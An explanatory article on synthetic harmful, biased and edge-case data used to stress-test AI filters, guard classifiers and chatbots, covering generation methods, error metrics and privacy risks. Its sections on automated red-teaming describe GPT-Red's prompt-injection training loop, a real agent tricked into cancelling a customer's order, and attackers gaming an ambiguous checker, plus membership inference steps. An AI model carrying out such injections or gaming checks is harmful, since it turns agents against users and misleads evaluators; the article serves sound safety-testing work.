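# Synthetic Malicious and Edge-Case Data for Stress-Testing AI Pipelines

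## What synthetic stress data is and why it is used

Synthetic stress data are artificial examples of harmful, biased or unusual material that developers feed to an AI system to find its failures before users do. A collection of these examples is called a synthetic stress set, and the generator that writes them is usually a program or a language model. Developers use them in place of inputs they cannot lawfully, safely or easily collect from real people.

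In July 2026 Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, and ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, released an early version of a suicide filter for chatbots. The model reads a chatbot's replies one at a time and flags any that encourage suicide or assist with it. Testing it directly would require many conversations in which a chatbot had given such replies to a real teenager. Those conversations are rare and private, and nobody wants more of them, so Mila wrote prompts that set out the rules and generated its training data from those. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the filter made almost no mistakes on 1,200 synthetic examples held back from training. On a smaller handcrafted set of indirect and coded cases, it caught about 89% of the dangerous replies. A check on real chatbot output was planned but not yet done. The central question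 about data of this kind is how well results like these predict performance on real output.

### Malicious, biased and edge-case examples

A malicious example contains harmful content or tries to elicit it from the system. Testers also apply the label to some requests made without malice, such as a person in crisis asking a chatbot about methods of self-harm, because a compliant answer would do damage. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, separates explicit attempts, which use forbidden language or try to trick the model, from implicit ones, which look innocent but touch on matters such as health, religion or money. It encourages testers to focus on implicit attempts because existing safety features will probably catch crude abuse.

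A biased example contains a stereotype about a group, or could lead the system to treat one group worse than another. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey of 372 studies, defines bias as a systematic skew in a model's output. It lists bias beside toxic content, harassment and offensive language, and warns that one text can fall into several of these categories. Because a skew seldom shows in a single answer, testers often write pairs of inputs that differ only in a person's age, gender or religion, and compare the replies. One definition in the survey covers stereotyped associations that persist in models that pass the standard tests for explicit bias.

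An edge case is a plausible input so rare that ordinary test data contain few or no examples of it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one from real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A user had invented a private code, with shapes and symbols for self-harm and colours for the strength of the urge. When later messages contained only the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag them, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A tester working from a list of risky topics would be unlikely to think of such a case.

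### What each kind tests along the pipeline

The pipeline covers every stage from collecting data to judging the finished system, and the same three kinds of example test something different at each stage. A data filter selects the text a model may learn from, and training adjusts the model on that text. A guard classifier is a separate model that checks what users type or what the chatbot replies. The target model is the model under test. In evaluation, a human or machine judge decides which outputs count as failures.

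| Stage | Malicious example | Biased example | Edge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Does harmful text slip through? | Does the filter delete harmless text because it mentions a particular group? | Does it throw out rare but valuable text, such as advice for helpline staff? |
| Training run | Does the model learn to refuse the request, or to fulfil it? | Does a skew in the data become a habit of the model? | Do a handful of examples change the model's behaviour at all? |
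| Guard classifier | Does it flag a dangerous request or reply? | Does it notice distress equally well in different dialects? | Does it catch slang, metaphor or a private code? |
| Target model | Does it decline and point to help? | Does its advice change when only the person's gender does? | Does it respond sensibly to something unfamiliar? |
| Evaluation | Does the judge recognise a harmful reply? | Does the judge mark the same reply differently for different groups? | Do the judge's instructions cover the case? |

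Guard classifiers can check the target model's inputs or its outputs, and each position needs its own examples. SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, published 200 test conversations for the guard that reads its users' messages and 100 for the guard that reads its chatbot's replies. The judge model can also fail on stress data. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of chatbot behaviour that may harm users psychologically, had to replace its usual judge for one category, encouragement to violate someone's privacy, because that model did not reliably return a verdict.

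A failure at one stage of a pipeline does not always reach the user. Among 20,000 real conversations with the Ash chatbot, Stamatis and colleagues confirmed 80 in which the safety classifier had missed suicidal thinking or self-harm. The chatbot still supplied crisis resources in 77 of them. Testing the classifier alone would have shown 80 failures, while testing the whole pipeline would have shown three.

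### Why developers avoid real data

Developers most often give privacy as their reason for using synthetic data. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that data-protection law in Estonia keeps software testers away from the government records that their applications will later process. The substitutes that agencies make by hand are often incomplete or describe people who could not exist. Even data from public sources can be restricted. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) presents a suicide-risk dataset from openly accessible Telegram groups, but only accredited mental-health and suicide-prevention institutions can access it, even with identifiers removed. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) treats large-scale testing of AI therapy on vulnerable people as unethical regardless of how their records are handled.

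Some material is illegal to possess. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, so a company cannot simply collect them to test a filter.

Adversarial testing can also harm the people who do it. Google warns that labelling the results means looking at troubling text and images, much as content moderators do. Synthetic inputs reduce this exposure but don't eliminate it, because a harmful reply to an invented question is as unpleasant to read as any other. Automatic classifiers can do the first sorting and leave people the doubtful cases.

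Real examples would be scarce even without the other obstacles. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, a team would have to read about two million randomly chosen messages to find a thousand of these. Designers of synthetic sets can choose the proportion. Sword Health's *MindGuard*, which presents a family of guard classifiers for mental-health conversations, describes a test set in which psychologists played patients and 3.7% of the messages signalled a risk that called for action. In the synthetic training set, the share was about 38%.

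Synthetic data also provide ground truth, which real transcripts rarely include. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers who invent a speaker know that speaker's true attributes, so they can check exactly what a system recovers from the conversation.

### How much real data goes into a synthetic set

The label "synthetic" covers material with very different debts to real people.

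At one end, a generator works from written rules alone. Akpinar and colleagues wrote specifications for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and offering itself as a substitute for human company. Each specification contained a definition, exceptions, and examples of permissible and impermissible behaviour. Software divided each behaviour into 20 subtypes and produced 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios per behaviour. The team then sent these to several chatbots and collected 47,062 usable replies. They used no conversations from real users. Of the usual methods, only this one uses no real data at the point of generation, although the language model that writes the examples learned to write from text by real people.

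Other datasets start from public examples. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) turned Reddit posts about mental health into 200 patient profiles. The posts supplied 55% of the personal details the team wanted, such as employment and symptoms of depression, and population statistics supplied the rest. A language model then played each patient in conversation with a chatbot. Using the posts made the dialogues resemble real accounts in some ways, but the researchers acknowledge that simulated patients may lack the ambiguity and inconsistency of real people in crisis.

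A team can also train a statistical model on confidential records and generate artificial ones from it, which ties the synthetic data much more closely to the real records. Tammisto and colleagues searched for ways to make realistic test data without touching raw records. Among 1,013 publications, they found 37 approaches that answered part of the question and nine that came closest. None met all their requirements, and most of the established methods needed direct access to the real data. A tester who isn't allowed to see the records can't use those methods, however private their output is.

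The least synthetic stress data consists of real records that developers strip of names and replay through a new system. Anthropic does this with conversations that users have submitted through a feedback button. Tammisto and colleagues caution that someone may be able to reverse the anonymisation.

Many datasets fit more than one of these categories. Lompo (2026) describes a filter for an assistant that talks with young people in English and French. Language models wrote many of its training conversations from invented personas, and others are rewritten from a public collection of dialogues. SonderMind states that its 300 scenarios contain no client data but that patterns in real interactions inspired some of them. A scenario based on a clinician's memory of actual clients is still connected to those clients, though less directly than a copied transcript.

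### Misses and false alarms

A filter can go wrong in two ways. It can pass something dangerous, which is a miss (a false negative), or flag something harmless, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Lompo tested the youth filter on 94 real conversations, with these results:

| | Filter flagged it | Filter passed it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversation | 37 | 5 misses |
| Other conversation | 8 false alarms | 44 |

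Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the filter catches, here 37 of 42, or 88%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 37 of 45, or 82%. The F1 score combines the two into one number, here 0.85. Lompo argues that the five misses were all borderline and that true recall may be higher. That could be so, but a developer who re-examines only the misses will find reasons to excuse some of them. A fair review would examine the 37 successes just as closely.

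Developers can trade missed risks for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the filter reacts. To compare filters, they often set each one to the same recall, the share of risky messages it catches, and compare the false alarm rates. Sword Health set each filter to catch 90% of risky messages and found that its own larger model wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 1B, a small general-purpose guard from Meta, wrongly flagged 71.3%. False alarms can also do harm, because a person who mentions an old trauma and gets a crisis script in return may stop confiding.

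Precision also depends on how common high-risk conversations are, which matters a great deal for stress sets. Almost half the conversations in Lompo's sample were high-risk. If the same filter, with the same error rates, screened 10,000 conversations of which 100 were high-risk, it would catch about 88 of those and raise some 1,500 false alarms, so only about one flag in eighteen would be correct. Stamatis and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations. Six contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The automated judge flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so only 6 of its 11 flags were correct even though it had cleared 99% of the safe conversations. With only six real cases, perfect recall is also weak evidence that the judge rarely misses one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

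### Finding, ranking and forecasting

Developers ask three different things of a stress set, and each needs its own evidence.

Finding a failure is the least demanding use of stress data. One plausible input and one correctly judged bad output are enough to show that a system can fail, however rare such inputs are. Akpinar and colleagues designed their messages to provoke the behaviours they were studying, so they say the set is not meant to estimate how common those behaviours are in natural conversation. Finding no failures does not show that a system is safe. All seven models that Stamatis and colleagues tested scored close to 100% on two of four published safety benchmarks, which may mean that the models are safe in those respects or that the questions have become too easy. SonderMind calls its scenarios a starting point and "not a standalone certificate of safety".

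A synthetic test ranks systems correctly if it puts them in the same order as real inputs would. Checking this requires running the same systems on both. Anthropic published a small comparison of this kind in December 2025. In constructed multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, its models Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 86%, 78% and 56% of cases. When they continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, the figures were 91%, 73% and 36%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between best and worst grew from 30 points to 55. However, three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the real conversations were a deliberately harder task.

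A synthetic test that is too easy can also hide which model is better. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports AUROC for the guard classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, an open model from Alibaba. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen risky conversation higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Both classifiers scored near 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On human-written text, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695.

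Forecasting a failure rate has the strictest requirements. The test examples must match production traffic (the inputs a deployed system receives from its users), or the tester must know how to weight them to match it. Someone must then compare the forecast with failures on real inputs. Stress sets are harder to use for this because, as Google explains, adversarial test sets concentrate on inputs likely to cause problems, while ordinary ones copy the distribution of inputs a product will receive. OpenAI built its mental-health tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

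Stress tests might still predict relative improvement, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. On its self-harm test, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9% between two versions of GPT-5, a reduction of about 61%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in production, where other new safeguards also contributed. For psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the reduction was 89% on the test and 65% in production. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, it was 94% on the test and about 80% in production. The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three cases but overstated it in two. OpenAI reports the production results only as reductions, so they don't show how often ChatGPT still fell short with real users.

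## How harmful, biased and unusual examples are generated

Most methods for generating stress-test data follow the same loop. A developer lists the categories the dataset should cover and uses a generator to write candidate examples for each. The developer then discards weak candidates, checks that the rest are labeled correctly, removes near-duplicates and measures how varied the remaining examples are. If a category has too few examples or they are too repetitive, the developer repeats the loop. The methods differ mainly in how they steer the generator, which determines the failures the dataset can reveal.

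### The loop in one dataset

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Some are guard classifiers, and others are general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. To test them on harmful requests, the team built a set of 1,400 items, with 100 in each of 11 harm categories and 300 benign requests for comparison.

The team first chose 11 categories. Three follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team derived the other eight from published taxonomies but adopted none of these whole, because some had more than 50 categories and others split cyberattacks into several entries while grouping assault, drug offences and harassment into one. Every category has 100 items, so the choice of categories sets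 the weights in the final score. A guard that misses every self-harm request loses as much as one that misses every privacy violation, however often each occurs in production traffic.

The plan for each category was 30 hand-written requests, 40 from existing safety datasets and 30 synthetic ones, so that no single author or source would dominate. For ethical reasons, nobody hand-wrote requests about harm to minors. The existing datasets had too few suitable examples for that category and for one called "Integrity & Quality". Extra synthetic items filled the gaps, bringing the number of synthetic items to 380.

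Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, an open model with few of the usual restrictions, wrote candidate requests from an instruction tailored to each category. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, selected the best 40, and a human check reduced these to 30. The team then paraphrased the synthetic requests to hide the generator's style. Two of the authors approved every item and reviewed together the ones they had disagreed about. They kept only requests that were plainly harmful or plainly benign, so the set does not test how a guard handles doubtful ones.

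The companion set, which tests guards on chatbot replies, received less human checking. A model wrote all the replies in its 1,300 request-reply pairs. One author read 20 pairs in each harm category, or 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Paraphrasing occasionally changed the exact meaning of a reply, and because it removed the generator's hedges, it could make a reply more harmful than the original even when the label was still correct.

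To find duplicates, developers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and drop items whose embeddings are too close. To measure diversity, they count distinct words and phrases, check how much wording the items share, or average the distances between embeddings. These measures compare only the texts, so a set can score as diverse and still cover the target model's weaknesses poorly. For example, a thousand differently worded requests can all exercise the same weakness.

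### Templates and swapped attributes

The oldest method, which needs no language model, is to write a sentence with a gap and fill the gap from a list. CheckList, a 2020 framework for testing language software, made this systematic. The tester names an ability, writes templates for it and states in advance how the output should respond to each change. For example, a program that rates the mood of a sentence should give the same answer if only a person's nationality changes. HateCheck applied the approach to hate-speech detectors in 2021. It included both hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it, and filled many of the templates with the names of different groups.

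With a template, the tester knows the right answer before running the test. But fifty examples made from one template are closer to one test repeated than to fifty different tests, and few people write in such a formulaic way.

Language models can swap identity terms in free-form text. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) used them this way to expand the training data for a family of guard classifiers. One model looked for terms for a gender, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Software then picked another term from the same category at random, and a model rewrote the sentence around it to keep it grammatical. People removed the bad results, and each remaining copy kept the original's label.

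Copying an example's label to a version that names a different group assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. This is usually true for insults, but not for a question about medicines in pregnancy, where replacing a woman with a man changes what a sensible reply would be. Different replies show that the system treated the people differently, but someone still has to decide whether it should have.

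### Prompts built from a harm taxonomy

A model told only to write harmful requests tends to repeat itself, so developers give it a different combination of harm, topic, setting and purpose each time. Some developers work from a constitution, a document of rules in ordinary language, instead of a list of categories.

*ShieldGemma* describes a full recipe of this kind. Google's Gemini model listed harmful topics and subtopics, along with uses such as emails, tweets and reports. Models then generated 50,000 user inputs and 50,000 pairs of input and reply from combinations of these, spread evenly over the harms, topics and uses. A critic model suggested how to make batches of examples more varied or difficult, and a generator used the suggestions to write 20,000 more. The team added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations for further variety.

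People could not label all 134,000 examples, so the team selected 15,000. An algorithm grouped the examples by their embeddings and favoured those that Gemma 1, an earlier Google model, classified with the least confidence, meaning that its predicted probability of a rule violation was closest to 0.5. The algorithm also kept 10% of the high-confidence examples in case the model had misclassified them, and drew from each group in turn to limit near-duplicates. Three people then labelled each selected example, and the team used the majority label. The instructions given to the generator could not serve as labels, because a model asked for a violation does not always produce one.

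Of these examples, 10,500 went into training and 4,500 into testing. The selection makes good use of the labellers' time, but it gives the test set more cases that Gemma 1 was uncertain about than a random sample would contain. A failure rate measured on this test set therefore depends partly on which cases an older model was uncertain about.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, added finer categories and outside evidence. A language model first drafted two levels of topics for a subject such as self-harm, and reviewers agreed on at least 90% of these. They disagreed much more about the third, most specific level, so the team fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce it. Reviewers judged 88% of the fine-tuned model's output accurate, compared with 60% for the original model.

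A second model then searched the web for documents about each topic and extracted the countries and social groups they mentioned. The generator combined this material with a type of user and a purpose to write each question. Every question has a record of its origins, so a tester can see whether failures cluster around one topic or group. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the search step can still invent information, in which case a question could look well grounded but have no factual basis.

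### Personas with a strategy

A persona steers the generator by describing a person for it to imitate. Demographic details alone often produce caricatures, so *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) separates who a person is from how that person behaves. Lee, Shin and colleagues reasoned that real users keep much the same identity online but change their behaviour from one discussion to the next.

The identity half is a profile with a username, a short biography, interests, areas of knowledge and a typical comment length. GPT-4o wrote each profile from a real Reddit discussion, a description of the user as a newcomer, regular or veteran, and the names of a few forums drawn at random from a list of 30,472. The other half is a strategy, with a name, a description of the intent and some examples. Most of the experiments used six strategies for trolling, the deliberate provocation of other users. The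 software paired identities and strategies at random, and a language model playing each combination added a synthetic comment to a real Reddit thread.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged an average of 96.8% of the comments harmful when the generator had a persona, compared with 90.4% when it had none. GPT-4o had written the profiles and was one of the three models that wrote the comments, so it was not an independent judge. Five people also classified 100 comments, half trolling and half deliberately harmless, and got an average of 88.8% right.

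Four existing detectors flagged an average of 13.5% of the synthetic trolling comments, compared with 24% and 29% of the comments in two existing trolling datasets. They flagged 31% of a version of the synthetic data built on categories of abuse, compared with 63% of the dataset that supplied those categories. Lee and colleagues set the detectors to flag comments at a score of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, so an overly strict threshold does not explain the misses. Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, one of the sample trolling comments mocks a video game for failing to appear at a trade show, which annoys its fans but probably breaks no rule that a safety filter enforces.

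### Control over where examples fall

In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) at Capital One guided their generator with numbers as well as words. They wanted more training data for small classifiers that detect harmful prompts, but a tester could use the same technique to fill gaps in a stress-test set.

In the first stage, they turned an existing example into a target vector t by adding up the embeddings of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to rebuild the text from this vector and the name of its category. Training minimised the following quantity:

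L = cross-entropy + α · Σᵢ wᵢ ‖t − eᵢ‖

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. In the second term, eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th output token, ‖t − eᵢ‖ is its distance from the target, and α, which the team set to 3, controls how much distance matters. The weight wᵢ equals exp(−‖t − eᵢ‖) divided by the sum of that expression over all output tokens, so the nearest tokens count most. If an output had two tokens at distances 1 and 3, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted distance would be 1.24, below the plain average of 2. The model can therefore keep the penalty low by placing one token near the target and writing the rest more freely. When the team instead compared the average of all tokens with the target, the model learned to write very short texts.

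The vector holds too little information to recover the original text exactly, so the model generates a new text that is similar. In the second stage, another model, Mixtral, rewrites each text to make it less similar to the original. The rewrite must pass three checks: its embedding must differ enough from the original's, its label must still fit according to an evaluating model, and it must include at least one of the requested changes. If it fails, the evaluating model outputs the reason and Mixtral tries again.

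The team trained two types of classifier and tested each on two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard. On BeaverTails, accuracy for one type rose from 58% with the original training data to 69% after the first stage and 70% after both. On WildGuard, its accuracy fell from 78% to 75% after the first stage, then rose to 80% after the second. Its average F1 score across categories improved at both stages. When the team used the same amount of rewritten text without filtering it through the checks, accuracy was two to five percentage points lower in all four comparisons.

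### Search with a reward for failure

Search methods use the target model's failures to guide what they generate, whereas the methods so far fix the content in advance. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier scored the replies for offensiveness. In one version they trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, using the offensiveness of the reply as the reward. A generator trained only on this reward tends to repeat one question that works, so they penalised it for drifting too far from the original model, and later systems rewarded variety directly.

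OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. It mainly tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop with an attacker and several defenders:

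1. The software picks an ordinary task, such as a web search, and one of the defenders.
2. It selects a place where an outsider could plausibly alter what the defender reads, and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker drafts some text, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any submission that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something an outsider could not reach. A rejected submission earns nothing.
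5. The defender carries out its task with the altered material in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task.
7. Training adjusts both models, and the loop repeats.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. As the defender learns to resist one approach, that approach stops working and the attacker must find another.

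In GPT-Red, the variety of attacks comes from the defenders the attacker faces. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They then tried an early version against nine fixed defenders and replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many of these attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Automated auditors extend the same adaptive approach to long conversations with a target model.

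GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of that lead comes from practising on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers with a single attempt and did considerably better with such practice. They also caution that people may think of scenarios and types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

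GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. This shows that a failure found in simulation can also occur in a working system, but not how often that happens, because the test involved only one agent and a simulation that OpenAI had built to resemble it closely.

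### Edge cases from earlier mistakes

Edge cases are hard to invent because the test is meant to find failures the tester doesn't already know about. Another approach is to start with inputs that some model has already got wrong and look for similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a set of questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

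The Google team began with mistakes that users had posted on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills. They wrote new seed questions for each skill and kept a seed only if at least one of five models answered it wrongly in four attempts. For each seed they wrote four variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture, while keeping the task equally hard. Each variant also had to make at least one of seven models fail. This left 315 families of five questions.

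The team then checked whether the questions were fair. Four people attempted each seed, and the team removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. After an audit, it removed another 115 families for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or problems with automatic grading. The team then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions in total.

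Testing only the seed questions would have missed many of the failures that Kelly and colleagues found. They gave each of 18 models six attempts at every question. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

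Small error rates also add up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt, but its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 answers in a row, was 92.4%. The average for the top five models was about 86%.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the set does not only record the faults of the models used to select it. But the team still chose the questions because models fail them, and Kelly and colleagues say that the set does not represent everyday use.

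### Common faults in generated sets

Safety-trained models often refuse to write harmful text. Rad and colleagues found Llama 3 less effective for this purpose and used Mixtral for the rewriting, while Waibl and colleagues chose models with fewer restrictions. Either way, the examples are limited by the knowledge and habits of the models that will produce them. Gaps can also arise because models lack skill. Waibl and colleagues translated 720 requests into languages that AI models handle poorly, to test whether guards would still recognise them. After five attempts, 74 translations still failed the quality check. Guards need testing in these languages because models are weak in them, but that weakness also makes the test examples hard to generate.

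Output that gets through tends to be stereotyped. A model asked for an abusive user writes the most typical one it can, so a guard that catches crude abuse scores well. Personas, critic models and varied opponents help counter this, but they only vary what their designers thought to vary. If nobody lists private codes as a topic or strategy, the generator is unlikely to produce a user like the one in the previous section, who described self-harm in shapes and colours.

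Wrong labels do the most damage in sets selected for difficulty. A question with a wrong reference answer makes every good model appear to fail, so a filter that keeps only failures will keep it. This may help explain why the audit of *Humanity's First Exam* removed 115 of the 251 families (46%) that had passed the human test. Search is even more prone to this problem, because the attacker is rewarded whenever the checker records a failure, even a mistaken one. In some of the exercises that Wallace and colleagues describe, attackers exploited ambiguities in the rules. One defender was instructed to avoid certain symbols, and an attacker could get the automatic checker to count a violation just by asking for an answer in Chinese.

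Synthetic items can make a test too easy if their style is recognisable. In the request set of *BELLS-O*, all 380 synthetic items are harmful, so a guard could flag them correctly just by recognising the generator's phrasing. Paraphrasing weakens that clue, but the paraphrasing model adds its own stylistic patterns, and only harmful items went through it. A safer design would use the same generator and paraphraser for both harmful and benign items.

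### Why more failures do not mean better predictions

Developers often judge a stress set by how many failures it provokes. *NodeSyn*, for example, reports failure rates up to five times as high as those on human-written questions. An answer to a medical advice question failed if it had no warning or disclosure that it came from an AI, and a reply about self-harm failed if a language model judge rated it harmful or risky.

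| Subject and model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, Model A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, Model B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, Model C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, Model D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, Model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm, Model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm, Model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
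| Self-harm, Model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

The fivefold figure comes only from Model C on self-harm. Averaged over the four models, the failure rate for NodeSyn questions is about twice that for human-written questions on self-harm and a quarter higher on medical advice. NodeSyn's advantage over generic synthetic questions is larger and more consistent. Detail seems to be part of the reason, since adding the third level of topics raised the average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% for medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% for self-harm.

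These figures support the claim that NodeSyn is good at finding failures, but they don't show that it predicts real failure rates better than the human-written questions do, because nobody knows the real rates for these models. The human-written self-harm material came from a dataset published with research on detecting suicidal thinking in online forums, so it would naturally provoke fewer failures than questions designed to provoke them.

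Some of the extra failures may come from the judging. Reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 automatic ratings, or 8.6%, which is large beside failure rates of 2% and 10%. Three guard classifiers also examined the self-harm conversations and flagged far fewer:

| Source of the questions | Guard Model A | Guard Model B | Guard Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.07% | 2.08% | 0.60% |
| Generic synthetic | 0.19% | 4.16% | 0.56% |
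| NodeSyn | 0.56% | 4.21% | 1.44% |

NodeSyn ranks highest here too, though its lead over generic synthetic questions is negligible for Guard Model B. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the guards miss subtle harm, which is plausible, but their judge also applied a stricter standard, under which a reply could count as risky for leaving out sources of help. For Model B, questions attributed to researchers and healthcare professionals were among the largest sources of unsafe ratings. A factual answer about the severity of injuries does not obviously harm a researcher just because it leaves out a helpline number.

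The human-written and NodeSyn questions also produced different rankings of the four models for medical advice, though not for self-harm. On medical advice, Model C had the lowest failure rate on the human-written questions and the second highest on NodeSyn's. A developer choosing a model for a health service would reach different conclusions from the two sets, and the higher failure rates in one set do not show which is more reliable.

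Making a test set more difficult can reveal more failures but make its estimate of the overall failure rate less accurate. Suppose 1% of the messages a chatbot receives are difficult, and it fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. Testing it only on difficult messages would reveal 200 times as many failures as testing it on the same number of easy ones, but the resulting estimate of 20% would be much further from the true rate than the 0.1% from easy messages.

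Results for a single model can vary just as widely. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Wallace and colleagues report failures in under 4% of attempts when GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 through material that the model reads while working. The failure rate ranged from about 11% to nearly 50% on the strongest attacks and unfamiliar tasks that they had held back from training. When they replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, the model resisted all of them.

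## Privacy attacks and legal cases: whether synthetic data avoids sensitive material

Developers use synthetic data largely to avoid private records and illegal content. But a synthetic example can still reveal a real person's record, and in some cases creating the example is a crime.

### How a generator can reveal private records

A generator trained on confidential records learns general patterns, such as how often people of a certain age take a certain medicine. If it is large enough and trains for long enough, it also learns details specific to individual records and may output a near copy of one. People with unusual records are the most exposed. If thousands of patients are women in their thirties with mild anxiety, a generator can invent another without drawing on any one of them. But if the file contains only one 91-year-old trawler captain with a gambling disorder, a synthetic patient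 of that description almost certainly came from that record.

Records can also leak without any copying. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Membership can be sensitive on its own: if every record came from a suicide-prevention clinic, anyone in the set was a patient there. The attacker needs to know roughly what the target's record contains. One common version of the attack then has four steps:

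1. The attacker collects records that resemble the private ones, perhaps from a public dataset.
2. The attacker trains many generators on samples of these, adding the target's record to half of the samples.
3. Each generator produces a synthetic dataset, and a classifier learns to tell which ones came from a generator that had seen the target.
4. The attacker runs this classifier on the dataset that the developer published.

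For an ordinary person, the two groups of datasets look alike and the classifier can only guess. An unusual record changes the synthetic data more, which makes it easier to detect. Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose an attack succeeds on all 20 unusual people in a group of 1,000 and guesses at random for the other 980. Its accuracy is 51%, close to chance, yet it exposes the same 20 people every time. A useful privacy test therefore reports how well the attack works against the most exposed records.

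Many developers only check that no synthetic record exactly matches a real one, so a generator that copied a captain's real record and changed only his age, from 91 to 90, would pass.

### Differential privacy and its cost for rare records

Differential privacy puts a limit on what any attack of this kind can achieve. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

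Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D might be the clinic's file with the captain's record and D′ the same file without it. The formula requires the method to produce any given result with nearly the same probability in both cases. The number ε, called the privacy budget, controls how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether the captain is in the file at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That maximum is 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5. Readers therefore need to know ε to judge how much protection a developer's claim of differential privacy offers.

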